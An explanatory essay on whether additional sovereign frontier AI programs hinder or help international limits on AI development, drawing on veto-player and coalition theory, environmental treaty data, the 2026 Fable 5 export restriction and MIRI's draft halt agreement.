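# Whether more sovereign frontier AI programs make international agreements harder to reach

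## National frontier models and the agreements they might complicate

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose abilities are at or near the best in the world. The United States and China make nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that every model to lead its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Many other governments now fund their own models, largely because they don't want to depend on either country.

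Researchers and campaigners want governments to agree on international limits to AI development, but national frontier AI programs may well make agreement harder. A treaty that limits frontier AI has to bind whoever can build it, so each new national program could add a government that must consent. A more hopeful view is that a country with its own laboratory has the engineers and the standing to bring the United States and China to a deal. AI diplomacy is too recent to settle the question alone, but arms control and environmental treaties offer decades of evidence.

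### What counts as a sovereign frontier program

"Sovereign AI" has no agreed definition, as Chavez notes in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026). Governments use the phrase for almost anything that puts models, data or computers under domestic control. The narrower term "sovereign frontier AI program" means a state-backed effort to train, under national control, a general-purpose model that matches or nearly matches the capability of the world's best.

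Many national AI projects fall short of a sovereign frontier program. A ministry that rents a foreign model can lose it if the supplier or the supplier's government ends the arrangement. Hosting foreign data centres puts chips on national soil, but the owner, and often the export licence, stay abroad. Adapting an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained numbers for anyone to download, gives a country a copy that nobody can take back, but not the ability to make the next one. South Korea's science ministry applied this distinction in January 2026, when it dropped the internet company Naver from its national model contest after finding that Naver's entry relied on a component from the Chinese company Alibaba.

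Chavez counted roughly 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. The number of new parties to a treaty would be smaller than the number of projects. His count includes projects to secure compute (the processing power used to train and run models, mostly from specialised AI chips) as well as projects to build models, and many of the models are meant for modest purposes, such as serving a national language.

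### Ten programs and their distance from the frontier

Ten countries outside the United States and China come up most often in this debate. Their efforts vary widely, and some barely count as programs.

| Country | Main developer and model | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral AI: Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | The public investment bank Bpifrance holds a stake in a private company |
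| Canada | Cohere: the Command models | The federal government pledged up to C$240 million in 2024 towards the company's compute |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind works in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet | The government puts money into AI chips and domestic start-ups |
| Germany | Fraunhofer research institutes and partners: Soofi | The federal government funds the consortium |
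| Japan | Several, among them Preferred Networks and the National Institute of Informatics | The economy ministry subsidises computing time |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, among others | The science ministry runs a contest and supplies chips to the teams |
| India | Sarvam AI and BharatGen | The IndiaAI Mission funds models and allocates subsidised compute |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute: the Falcon models | The institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government |
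| Saudi Arabia | Humain: the Arabic-language ALLaM | The sovereign wealth fund owns the company |
| Switzerland | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre: Apertus (September 2025) | Public institutions built the model on a public machine |

France's lag behind the frontier is the clearest to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, and Epoch AI gives Mistral Medium 3.5 a score of 142.5. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024, sixteen months before Mistral's release. The best American model on the list that week, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 19-point gap also comes to about sixteen months. The score's margin of error is roughly three points either way, which could shorten the lag by a few months but not eliminate it.

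China is much closer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, about five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June and scored 162.5. Mistral also trails the Chinese laboratories. By July 2025, Alibaba had a model that scored higher than Mistral did in April 2026.

Comparable scores for the other programs are scarce or old. The Emirates' Falcon-180B scored 111.7 in September 2023, when GPT-4 had already reached 126.2. For Germany there is only a judgement from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, which rates both Mistral and Soofi "mid-tier at best" in its comparison of the AI race. By contrast, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that, according to officials, Chinese and Japanese models had closed in faster than intelligence agencies expected. That claim deserves some weight, but it is an impression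 from unnamed officials rather than a score.

On the available measurements, none of the ten clearly has a frontier program in the strict sense. They have attempts, early-stage programs, or projects that politicians describe as frontier programs. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models of 2026 are four months behind the best closed ones on average. A government that downloads the best open model is therefore closer to the frontier than France is with its national champion.

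A country that launches a sovereign AI program does not necessarily gain the ability to break a global limit, though people tend to assume it does. The program can still affect a treaty, because negotiations take years and a government may refuse a limit for the sake of the model it hopes to have.

### Why governments build

The economic case against building national frontier models is strong. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) argues that most states could never sustain frontier infrastructure, because the United States and China hold over 90 per cent of AI data-centre capacity. It recommends that governments secure access to the best foreign models and focus on using them well. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that full independence is out of reach for almost every country, because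 none controls every layer of the supply chain, from minerals to software.

Governments build anyway, and their reasons aren't foolish. The first is continued access. A hospital system or a tax office that runs on a foreign model stops if the supplier stops. Security is closely related, since few defence ministries want a foreign company's cloud to process their military data or a foreign court to have a claim on it. Then there is industrial policy: a government that expects AI to drive growth wants some of the companies, salaries and engineers at home. (Language belongs partly here, since a model that handles Hindi or Arabic badly is a worse product in India or Saudi Arabia.)

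The remaining reason is a stronger position in emerging international rules and standards, which Tanner and colleagues list among the main arguments that governments make for sovereignty. This motive bears most directly on treaties, because it assumes that a country with a model is taken more seriously than a country without one.

In June 2026, a workshop held by Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment discussed the motives of middle powers, the states with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. According to the resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the sovereignty debate in many of these countries centers on dependence, market concentration and geopolitical subordination, rather than on large cross-border dangers such as biological weapons or rogue AI agents. If that's right, most governments aren't building models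 in order to broker safety agreements, however they may later use them.

### The Fable 5 restriction of June 2026

The fear of losing access came true on 12 June 2026, when the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for vetted users, and Fable 5, released three days earlier, was a version of it with added safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone.

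In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, though this is the account of one party to the dispute. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after they were imposed. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reported that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

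European politicians reacted to the shutdown within a day. An Armenian round-up, mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ»* (2026), includes responses from across the political spectrum. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be cut off overnight. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wanted access to Fable 5 restored and called on the Netherlands to speed up work on its own models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked the shutdown to technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

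Researchers shared the alarm but disagreed about how Europe should respond. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, data-centre investments and credible trade threats. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, wants both European laboratories and a coalition of middle powers to bargain for access in case the laboratories fail.

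Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the fear overblown. He thinks the administration hastily used the only legal tool it had, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it. He also explains why the fear persists. When the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, that same month, it did not get the guaranteed access to American chips and models that its negotiator had asked for above all.

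The movement towards national models was under way before the restriction, since Chavez had recorded the tripling of projects five months earlier. The restriction gave its advocates a concrete example, although analysts in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* report that most European businesses still put performance first. The lesson foreign governments took from it is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty. Washington had treated a model as too dangerous to share, but according to the Stanford memo, the reaction abroad was mainly about American power to cut off access and only secondarily about the danger.

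### The agreements on offer

Proposals for international limits come in four broad kinds, and an extra national program matters more to some of them than to others.

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the compute that may go into one training run, or that one country may hold. Compute is attractive to treaty drafters because they can put a number on it. A common approximation for language models is

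training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, tokens are the fragments of text that it learns from, and the result counts arithmetical operations. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The Swiss could carry on as before. A cap on a country's total stock of chips would work quite differently, and could bind a state that hosts large foreign data centres and has never trained a model at all.

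A pause is an agreement to stop training models above a stated level, for a period or until the parties meet some condition. It is more vulnerable to non-participants than a cap set well above current practice, because a laboratory that keeps working gains on those that have stopped.

A verification regime is the set of inspections, measurements and data exchanges that parties use to check that others keep an agreement. It usually accompanies a cap or a pause, and it requires cooperation from the governments that control the sites inspectors need to see. A non-binding declaration requires much less, because governments only state a common aim and nobody checks whether they follow it. If a state stays away, the show of unity is weaker, but the other states are not released from any obligation.

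Demands for limits have so far come mostly from outside government. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" renewed the call for limits in July 2026, weeks after the Fable 5 affair had pushed several governments towards building more.

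The Stanford memo raises the idea that the United States could offer assured access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. Such access would be a side payment, the treaty term for money, technology or access that a party receives for joining. The memo acknowledges that many governments don't trust American assurances, that countries with nothing Washington wants have little to bargain with, and that commitments about catastrophic risk have little appeal to governments that put economic development first.

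### Two hypotheses and three roles

A state with a stake in a treaty does not necessarily have a veto over it, and much of the argument about sovereign AI and treaties goes wrong by assuming that it does. A veto player is a party whose refusal is enough to stop an agreement from taking effect or from working. A state can have a legal veto through the treaty's entry-into-force rule, which sets which states, or how many, must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. Any state the rule names can block the treaty by not ratifying. Once a treaty is in force, a state outside it has a practical veto if it can do enough of what the treaty forbids to make the members give up.

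An interested party also cares about the outcome, and may lobby, complain or ask for an exemption, but the agreement can still work if it refuses to join. Switzerland would be an interested party under the hypothetical cap of 10²⁵. A broker drafts an agreement, convenes the talks or mediates between the parties, but the main burden of the agreement falls on others. The same government can be a broker in one negotiation and a veto player in another.

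A country without a frontier model can still block an agreement. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose lithography machines chipmakers need, and that chokepoint (a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can cut everyone else off) could matter more to a compute cap than any Dutch laboratory. In a smaller example, France held up the European Union's entry into Pax Silica until it had informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. France has Mistral, but by Reiners' account its objection was about trade in hardware.

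Separating these roles makes the two hypotheses testable. The veto hypothesis is that each new program makes agreement harder by adding a party whose consent is needed. If it's true, agreements should come later, be weaker or fail more often as the number of program owners grows, and the record should show owners rejecting agreements to protect their programs. Cases in which the main powers went ahead without the newcomers would count against it, as would cases in which states without a program blocked an agreement.

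According to the broker hypothesis, a program gives its owner the standing and expertise to bring others to agreement. If so, successful brokers should disproportionately be program owners, and their programs should have given them something they couldn't have had otherwise, such as an invitation to the talks or staff who could judge a technical claim. Effective brokers without their own programs would be evidence against the hypothesis.

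Both could be true of the same country at different moments, and both could be false. There's also an obvious trap: states that can afford a frontier program tend to be large and rich, with big diplomatic services, and they would have influence anyway. The useful comparisons are therefore with states of similar weight that never built the thing. Four questions, asked of every case, keep the comparison honest:

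1. Who had a program when the negotiations took place, and how advanced was it?
2. Whose consent did the agreement require, by its own rules or in practice?
3. What did the program buy its owner: a veto, a seat, expertise, a side payment, or nothing?
4. What happened to the agreement?

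## What bargaining theory predicts when a party is added

The simplest argument that more programs make agreement harder is that each added state is another that could refuse. Suppose a treaty needs the consent of every state with a program, and each state agrees with probability 0.9 regardless of what the others do. The chance of a treaty among n states is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 per cent for two states, 59 per cent for five and 35 per cent for ten.

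Both assumptions behind this calculation are doubtful. Governments don't decide independently: a Chinese signature would make an American one more likely, and the two together would change the decision in Paris or Seoul. In the extreme case where either everybody agrees or nobody does, the chance stays at 90 per cent however many states there are. (Dependence can also hurt. If a state would rather stay outside a treaty that others have joined, their consent makes its own less likely.)

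Not every treaty needs all the negotiating states to join. If ten states negotiate, each with the same 0.9 chance of joining, a treaty that takes effect once any eight have joined has a 93 per cent chance of success. Entry-into-force rules vary widely, and drafters can choose them.

The bigger problem is the 0.9, because it stands in for what each government wants. Adding a party that wants roughly what the others want affects the chance of agreement very differently from adding one that strongly opposes the idea.

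### Veto players and the absorption rule

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, takes preferences into account. He studies how easily a domestic government can change an existing policy when several parties, chambers or presidents must agree. He measures this by the "winset" of the status quo, the set of proposals that would defeat the existing policy. When every player has a veto, these are the proposals that all of them prefer to it. Adding a veto player can leave the winset unchanged but can never enlarge it, because any proposal the larger group accepts is also acceptable to the original members.

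In an example with invented numbers, a compute cap is a point on a line from 0 (a complete halt) to 100 (no limit, the status quo). Each party has an ideal cap and accepts any cap closer to that ideal than 100 is, so a party with ideal i accepts everything between 2i − 100 and 100.

| Parties' ideal points | Caps that all of them accept |
|---|---|
| 70 and 80 | 60 to 100 |
| 70, 80 and 75 | 60 to 100 |
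| 70, 80 and 95 | 90 to 100 |
| 70, 80 and 100 | None |

The party at 75 has a full veto, but adding it makes no difference because it accepts every cap that the party at 80 accepts. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", and *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) states the rule for any number of issues: a new veto player changes nothing if its ideal point lies within the Pareto set of the existing ones. The Pareto set contains the positions from which no move would suit all of them. On a line, it is the stretch between the outermost ideal points. In this example, a newcomer at 30 would also change nothing, since it prefers any limit to the status quo. Only a party less keen on limits than the least keen existing party would shrink the range.

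Adding the party at 95 makes the treaty much weaker. If the state at 70 drafts the treaty and only has to satisfy the state at 80, it can get a cap of 70. If it also has to satisfy the newcomer, it must settle for a cap just above 90. There would still be a treaty, but it would restrict very little, and counting signatures alone would not reveal the difference.

When there is more than one issue, a moderate position on the cap doesn't guarantee that a third government falls within the other two's range. If those two both want inspections, a government that wants a cap of 75 but refuses foreign inspectors is outside that range and could block a deal that looked safe. Tsebelis shows that a third player can empty the winset in this way, even when the first two have many deals they would both accept.

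He gives an example from France. When the right won a parliamentary majority under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, the new government tried to legislate by ordinance, which needed the president's signature. Mitterrand refused to sign. The same power would not have mattered in the hands of a president from the government's own side. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which Mitterrand could not veto. Treaty drafters have a similar option if they can find a form of agreement that works without the difficult party.

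A sovereign AI program belongs to a country that could already refuse a treaty, as France could before Mistral existed. The program may move the government's ideal point, or make its consent necessary where others could previously ignore it. It isn't clear which way the ideal point would move. A government whose best laboratory is sixteen months behind might welcome a cap that holds the leaders still while it catches up, or it might fear that any cap will stop its laboratory before it gets there. The veto hypothesis holds only if the second reaction is more common.

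Tsebelis's theory also assumes that a decision binds those who opposed it, as a law does, but a treaty binds only the states that join. The states at 70 and 80 can therefore leave out the state at 95 and sign a cap of 75. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much harm the excluded state can do and how tempting it is to become an outsider.

### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

The economist Scott Barrett analyzes that temptation in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No third party can enforce such agreements, so staying in must be in each member's interest. Barrett calls an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

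In the version easiest to follow, N identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each country's net benefit is

NB = wQ − cq²/2,

where q is its own cut, Q is the total cut by everybody, w is what a country gains from each unit cut anywhere, and c sets how fast its own costs rise. A country acting alone cuts until the cost of one more unit equals its own gain, which gives q = w/c. If k countries sign an agreement, each also counts the gains to the other signatories and cuts k times as much. Outsiders enjoy the cleaner air and carry on as before.

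A paper from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works this through for ten countries, with w at 10 and c at 0.25.

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 6 | 8,800 | 15,800 | 116,000 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 20,600 | 138,800 |
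| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Once three countries have signed, a fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it doesn't join. The agreement stops at three, even though all ten countries would be more than three times better off if everyone signed. Those three secure about 12 per cent of the gains from full cooperation.

The stable coalition stays at three countries even as more are involved, so it captures a smaller share of the possible gains. By the same formula, that share is 100 per cent with three countries, 45 per cent with five and 3 per cent with twenty. This is a much better argument than multiplying probabilities for the claim that more programs make agreements harder to reach, because it doesn't require unanimity and it explains why governments refuse.

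If a country leaves an emissions agreement, the remaining members cut their own emissions less, which hurts the country that left. In a large group, each country is a small part of the problem, so the others have reason to reduce their cuts only a little, and this punishment is too mild to keep anyone in.

Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable coalition in the FAO paper ranges from no countries to all of them. Large coalitions are stable mainly when cooperation adds little. In a variant where rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve biodiversity, 71 countries can sustain full cooperation when the total gain is 0.02, but only three can when it is 1,823. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, reaches a similar result. The number of countries that can sustain cooperation depends on the problem, and can be below three or as high as 200, but global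 agreements hold only when the gains are small.

Repeating the game helps less than one might hope. In FAO's version, any number of countries can sustain full cooperation by threatening to abandon it forever after a single breach, provided they care enough about the future. But after a breach, every country, including the injured ones, would do better by resuming cooperation. A country considering a breach knows this, so the threat deters it less.

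The model treats countries as identical, but two countries make nearly all frontier AI models, and the most important agreement may be one between them. The assumption therefore makes many small programs look more threatening to an agreement than they are. However, the model is too optimistic if one capable outsider is enough to make the members of an AI pause give up, since one outsider does only limited harm to a pollution treaty.

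### Small groups and conditional treaties

The idea that small groups cooperate more easily is older than Barrett's model. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that each member of a small group receives a large share of any common benefit, and that one member may gain enough to provide it alone. Barrett's 1998 paper formally proves Olson's conjecture about small numbers. Thomas Schelling, in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), asked how many participants it takes for them to benefit from cooperating even if everyone else free-rides. In the table above the answer is two, because two signatories get 4,000 each instead of 3,800 even though the other eight parties free-ride.

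Applied to AI, Schelling's question is whether the United States and China would both be better off under a shared limit even if everyone else ignored it. If so, a new program in another country leaves the deal intact as long as it stays well behind theirs. If that program caught up, the deal would need at least three participants instead of two.

Drafters can also change the incentives with a minimum-participation clause, which brings a treaty into force once a set number of states join, whichever states they are. Suppose the threshold in the ten-country example is six. Each of the first six countries knows there will be no treaty unless it joins, so it joins and gets 8,800 instead of 3,800. A seventh stays out because it would get 11,000 inside the treaty and 15,800 outside. The clause doubles the coalition's size without making any country worse off.

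Requiring all ten countries to join may not prevent holdouts, because the other nine could drop the requirement. With the clause in force, each country would choose between 20,000 with a treaty and 3,800 without one. But if one country refused, the other nine would get 16,600 each by going ahead without it, so they would gain by dropping the clause. A holdout that expects them to do so can expect 32,600 for itself. If the nine are committed to the clause, the holdout has a legal veto instead, which it can use over an unrelated quarrel. The 1996 nuclear test ban took that risk by requiring 44 named states to ratify it.

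Conditional promises still have the great advantage that one party's consent encourages others to consent. According to *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, climate negotiations change from a free-rider problem to a coordination problem if every nation prefers to do its part provided that a majority of the others do theirs. There are then several possible outcomes, some better for everyone than others. But the promises have to be binding. In *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, each of two countries promises further cuts in proportion to the other's, and if both are free to break that promise, they emit as much as they would have without it.

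### What a new party can bring to the deal

A new party can also make an agreement possible, whereas in the arguments so far it has been at best harmless. In *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983), the negotiation scholar James Sebenius treats the parties and issues as things that negotiators can choose. He finds that adding either can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every side prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it.

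In another invented case, country A would lose 30 from a cap and country B would gain 20. B can't fully compensate A, so they reach no deal. Adding country C, which would gain 15 from the cap and is willing to pay for it, makes a deal possible. B and C can together offer A up to 35, and a payment of 31 leaves all three better off. If C instead had its own laboratory and expected to lose 10 from the cap, A and C together would need 40 in compensation, and B could still offer only 20.

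Side payments can enlarge Barrett's coalitions too. His fourth country needs just over 600 to join, and its joining is worth 1,000 to each of the three members, so they can easily afford to pay it. But each original member could then earn 6,200 by leaving, more than it gets by staying, so the payment works only if something else commits the three to staying. Penalties can also enlarge coalitions. The *Earth stewardship* article attributes part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, to its threat of trade restrictions against states that stayed out.

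To help, a new party needs something the others want, but that need not be a frontier model. Money, chipmaking equipment, electricity or a large market might serve as well. A domestic program can even make agreement harder. The side payment raised in the Stanford memo is assured access to American models, which is less useful to a country with a decent model of its own. The United States would have to offer that country more, or something else. The broker hypothesis is therefore narrower than the claim that additional parties can help, because it requires the program itself to provide what the others want.

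Adding parties also makes negotiation more work. Two states have one bilateral relationship to manage, five have ten, and ten have 45. Sebenius lists complexity and transaction costs among the factors that can upset the simple analysis. Even so, Touval notes in *Multilateral Negotiation* that talks among many parties are an accepted and effective way to reach settlements, despite their reputation for being cumbersome.

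### Evidence from 211 environmental treaties

If countries joined treaties in large numbers only when the commitments were weak, demanding treaties should attract fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, using 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They recorded from the texts whether each treaty had certain features and counted how many states had ratified it by 2006. They used a negative binomial regression, which is suited to counts, and controlled for each treaty's subject and how many years it had been open.

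| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific quantitative targets | −30% |
| Monitoring provisions | No significant effect |
| Enforcement provisions | No significant effect |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Numerical targets deterred states from joining, and a compute cap is a numerical target. Monitoring and enforcement apparently did not deter them. The results for assistance support Sebenius's point about side payments, although the 648 per cent figure is hard to take at face value. Treaties meant for nearly every country are the most likely to offer help to poor countries, so the help may partly reflect an expectation that many states would join. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but could not fully control for it.

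The paper also concedes that many of the enforcement provisions may be nominal. A state has little reason to fear an inspection clause that nobody will use. It would have more reason to fear an AI verification regime with access to data centres, so this result is weak evidence of how governments would receive one.

Two other limits matter more for the question of added parties. The data include only completed treaties, so they omit any negotiation that collapsed because it had too many parties. The study also counts every ratification equally. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases therefore scores well, with 109 ratifications against a predicted 64, even though the United States never ratified it. An AI treaty with 109 members but without the United States would have failed. The study gives good reason to doubt that wide membership always makes a treaty shallow, but it can't show that another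 frontier program would be harmless.

The trade-off may be weak for a theoretical reason. Gilligan (2004) showed with a formal model that it arises only when all members must adopt the same level of policy. If each can have its own, a reluctant state doesn't weaken the others' commitments. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, finds that the few existing comparisons across treaties are consistent with his argument. In the earlier example, the party at 95 could accept a cap of 95 on itself while the other two kept theirs at 75. However, setting different caps for different countries creates other disputes, mostly over which countries get the low ones.

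### More danger in the race, or more difficulty in agreeing

The claim that more competitors make AI more dangerous and the claim that they make a treaty harder to reach need separate arguments, though advocates of limits often treat the first as evidence for the second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides an argument for the first. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each draws a level of capability at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

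When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Adding teams also always raises the risk when everyone knows everyone's capability, but not always when each team knows only its own. In that last case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk in that case is 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

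When capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a team that everyone knows to be third or worse does not affect it. The French program is in that position, according to the capability scores available so far, and any other program that far behind would be too. Such programs would add to the danger only if they caught up, or if the leaders wrongly believed they had.

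The teams in the model can't sign agreements, so it doesn't describe bargaining. Greater danger may even make an agreement easier to reach. The party at 95 rejected every cap below 90 because it found having no limits acceptable. If it came to dislike an unrestrained race as much as a cap of 60, it would accept anything above 60, and the range acceptable to all three parties would be as wide as it was before that party joined. Barrett's results are a reason not to rely on this, because even when cooperation would bring large gains, parties are still tempted to leave it to others.

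Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would address both problems. A joint European laboratory of the kind Kutyniok proposed after the Fable 5 shutdown would put one program, and perhaps one negotiator, in place of several. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is always safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. With two teams and µ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent when capabilities become public. This creates a difficulty for treaty drafters, because a verification regime requires governments to reveal some of that information. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to build the trust that an agreement needs.

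## Whose consent the draft AI agreements require

No governments have agreed on a binding limit on frontier AI, so the rules for reaching one exist only in drafts. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out the institute's proposal for a halt that could last decades, though they admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

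### A council of two

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Governments would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspectors. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of AI compute, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

A limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations for training a model is low enough to restrict many modest national programs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation and Switzerland's Apertus about six times, so Switzerland could not have built its model under the limit.

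At first, only the United States and China would have a vote on the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can overrule the technical body that runs the system day to day. A training run in the monitored band needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, wherever the computer is, so a university in Lausanne would need both signatures. The Council may invite other governments to its discussions but doesn't have to give them a vote.

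According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council may never grow beyond its first two members, the United States and China, whose consensus is also enough to amend the agreement. The summary sketches a path to adoption in which these two negotiate the limits and test the inspections before other countries join, so countries that joined later would mostly be accepting terms they had not written.

Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes because that keeps the agreement quick and flexible. Under their emergency procedure, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold at once if somebody discovers a much more efficient training method, but the change lapses after thirty days unless every Council member approves it. A single veto therefore restores the looser limit. Because that limit becomes more dangerous as training methods improve, each extra seat on the Council is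 a bigger risk than it would be in most treaties.

Even a council of two has this problem, because a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs consensus, and the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues compensate by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. That might reassure those two countries, but it does much less for India or France, which would be subject to inspections they couldn't block.

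The draft leaves room for more Council members, particularly states with "specific leverage over AI development", which might come from a chip factory as well as a frontier model. Scher and colleagues expect that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their interests, and they leave the seats to be negotiated. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, may not be able to sign at all because of its disputed status. MIRI proposes copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft can't work without Taiwan's cooperation, even though Taiwan doesn't appear among the countries with a leading national model.

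### What happens to those who stay out

MIRI has also published an essay that proposes attracting states that refuse to join with access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with monitoring costs. States that still refuse would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, couldn't sell AI services to members, and could face sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows cyber or military action against a facility where people are trying to build superintelligence.

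So the draft needs two governments to consent and proposes to pressure the rest. But the essay gives reasons to doubt that two would be enough. It says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and it names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players because they control links in the supply chain. Their hardware would give these states a practical veto, whatever the quality of their models.

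The best support for the veto hypothesis in the MIRI proposal is that a national program makes a country outside the agreement more troublesome. MIRI worries that researchers will move to countries without restrictions, that members will hide forbidden projects there, and that unregulated companies will undercut regulated ones and lobby against joining. A country that already has a laboratory, chips, and money for salaries is a much better destination for an emigrating researcher than a country starting from nothing.

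Pressure probably wouldn't bring such countries in. MIRI's examples are North Korea and Iran, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has 191 parties and is usually considered a success. But Scher and colleagues hold that one superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, and by that standard four failures would be far too many.

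### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

MIRI's draft agreement can't begin until the United States and China both want it. Under another proposal, designed to work alongside MIRI's inspection rules, the middle powers would sign first and then press the superpowers to join. Its drafters argue that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. The usual alternative is to ally with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins, but that would not protect them if the technology escaped everyone's control.

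The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. This minimum-participation clause names no country, so no country has a legal veto. In round figures, the European Union has 17 per cent of world output and less than 6 per cent of the people, while India has 18 per cent of the people and less than 4 per cent of the output. Together they would just pass both thresholds. Without India, the Europeans would need half a dozen other populous countries, so India would be very hard to replace even if it had never trained a model.

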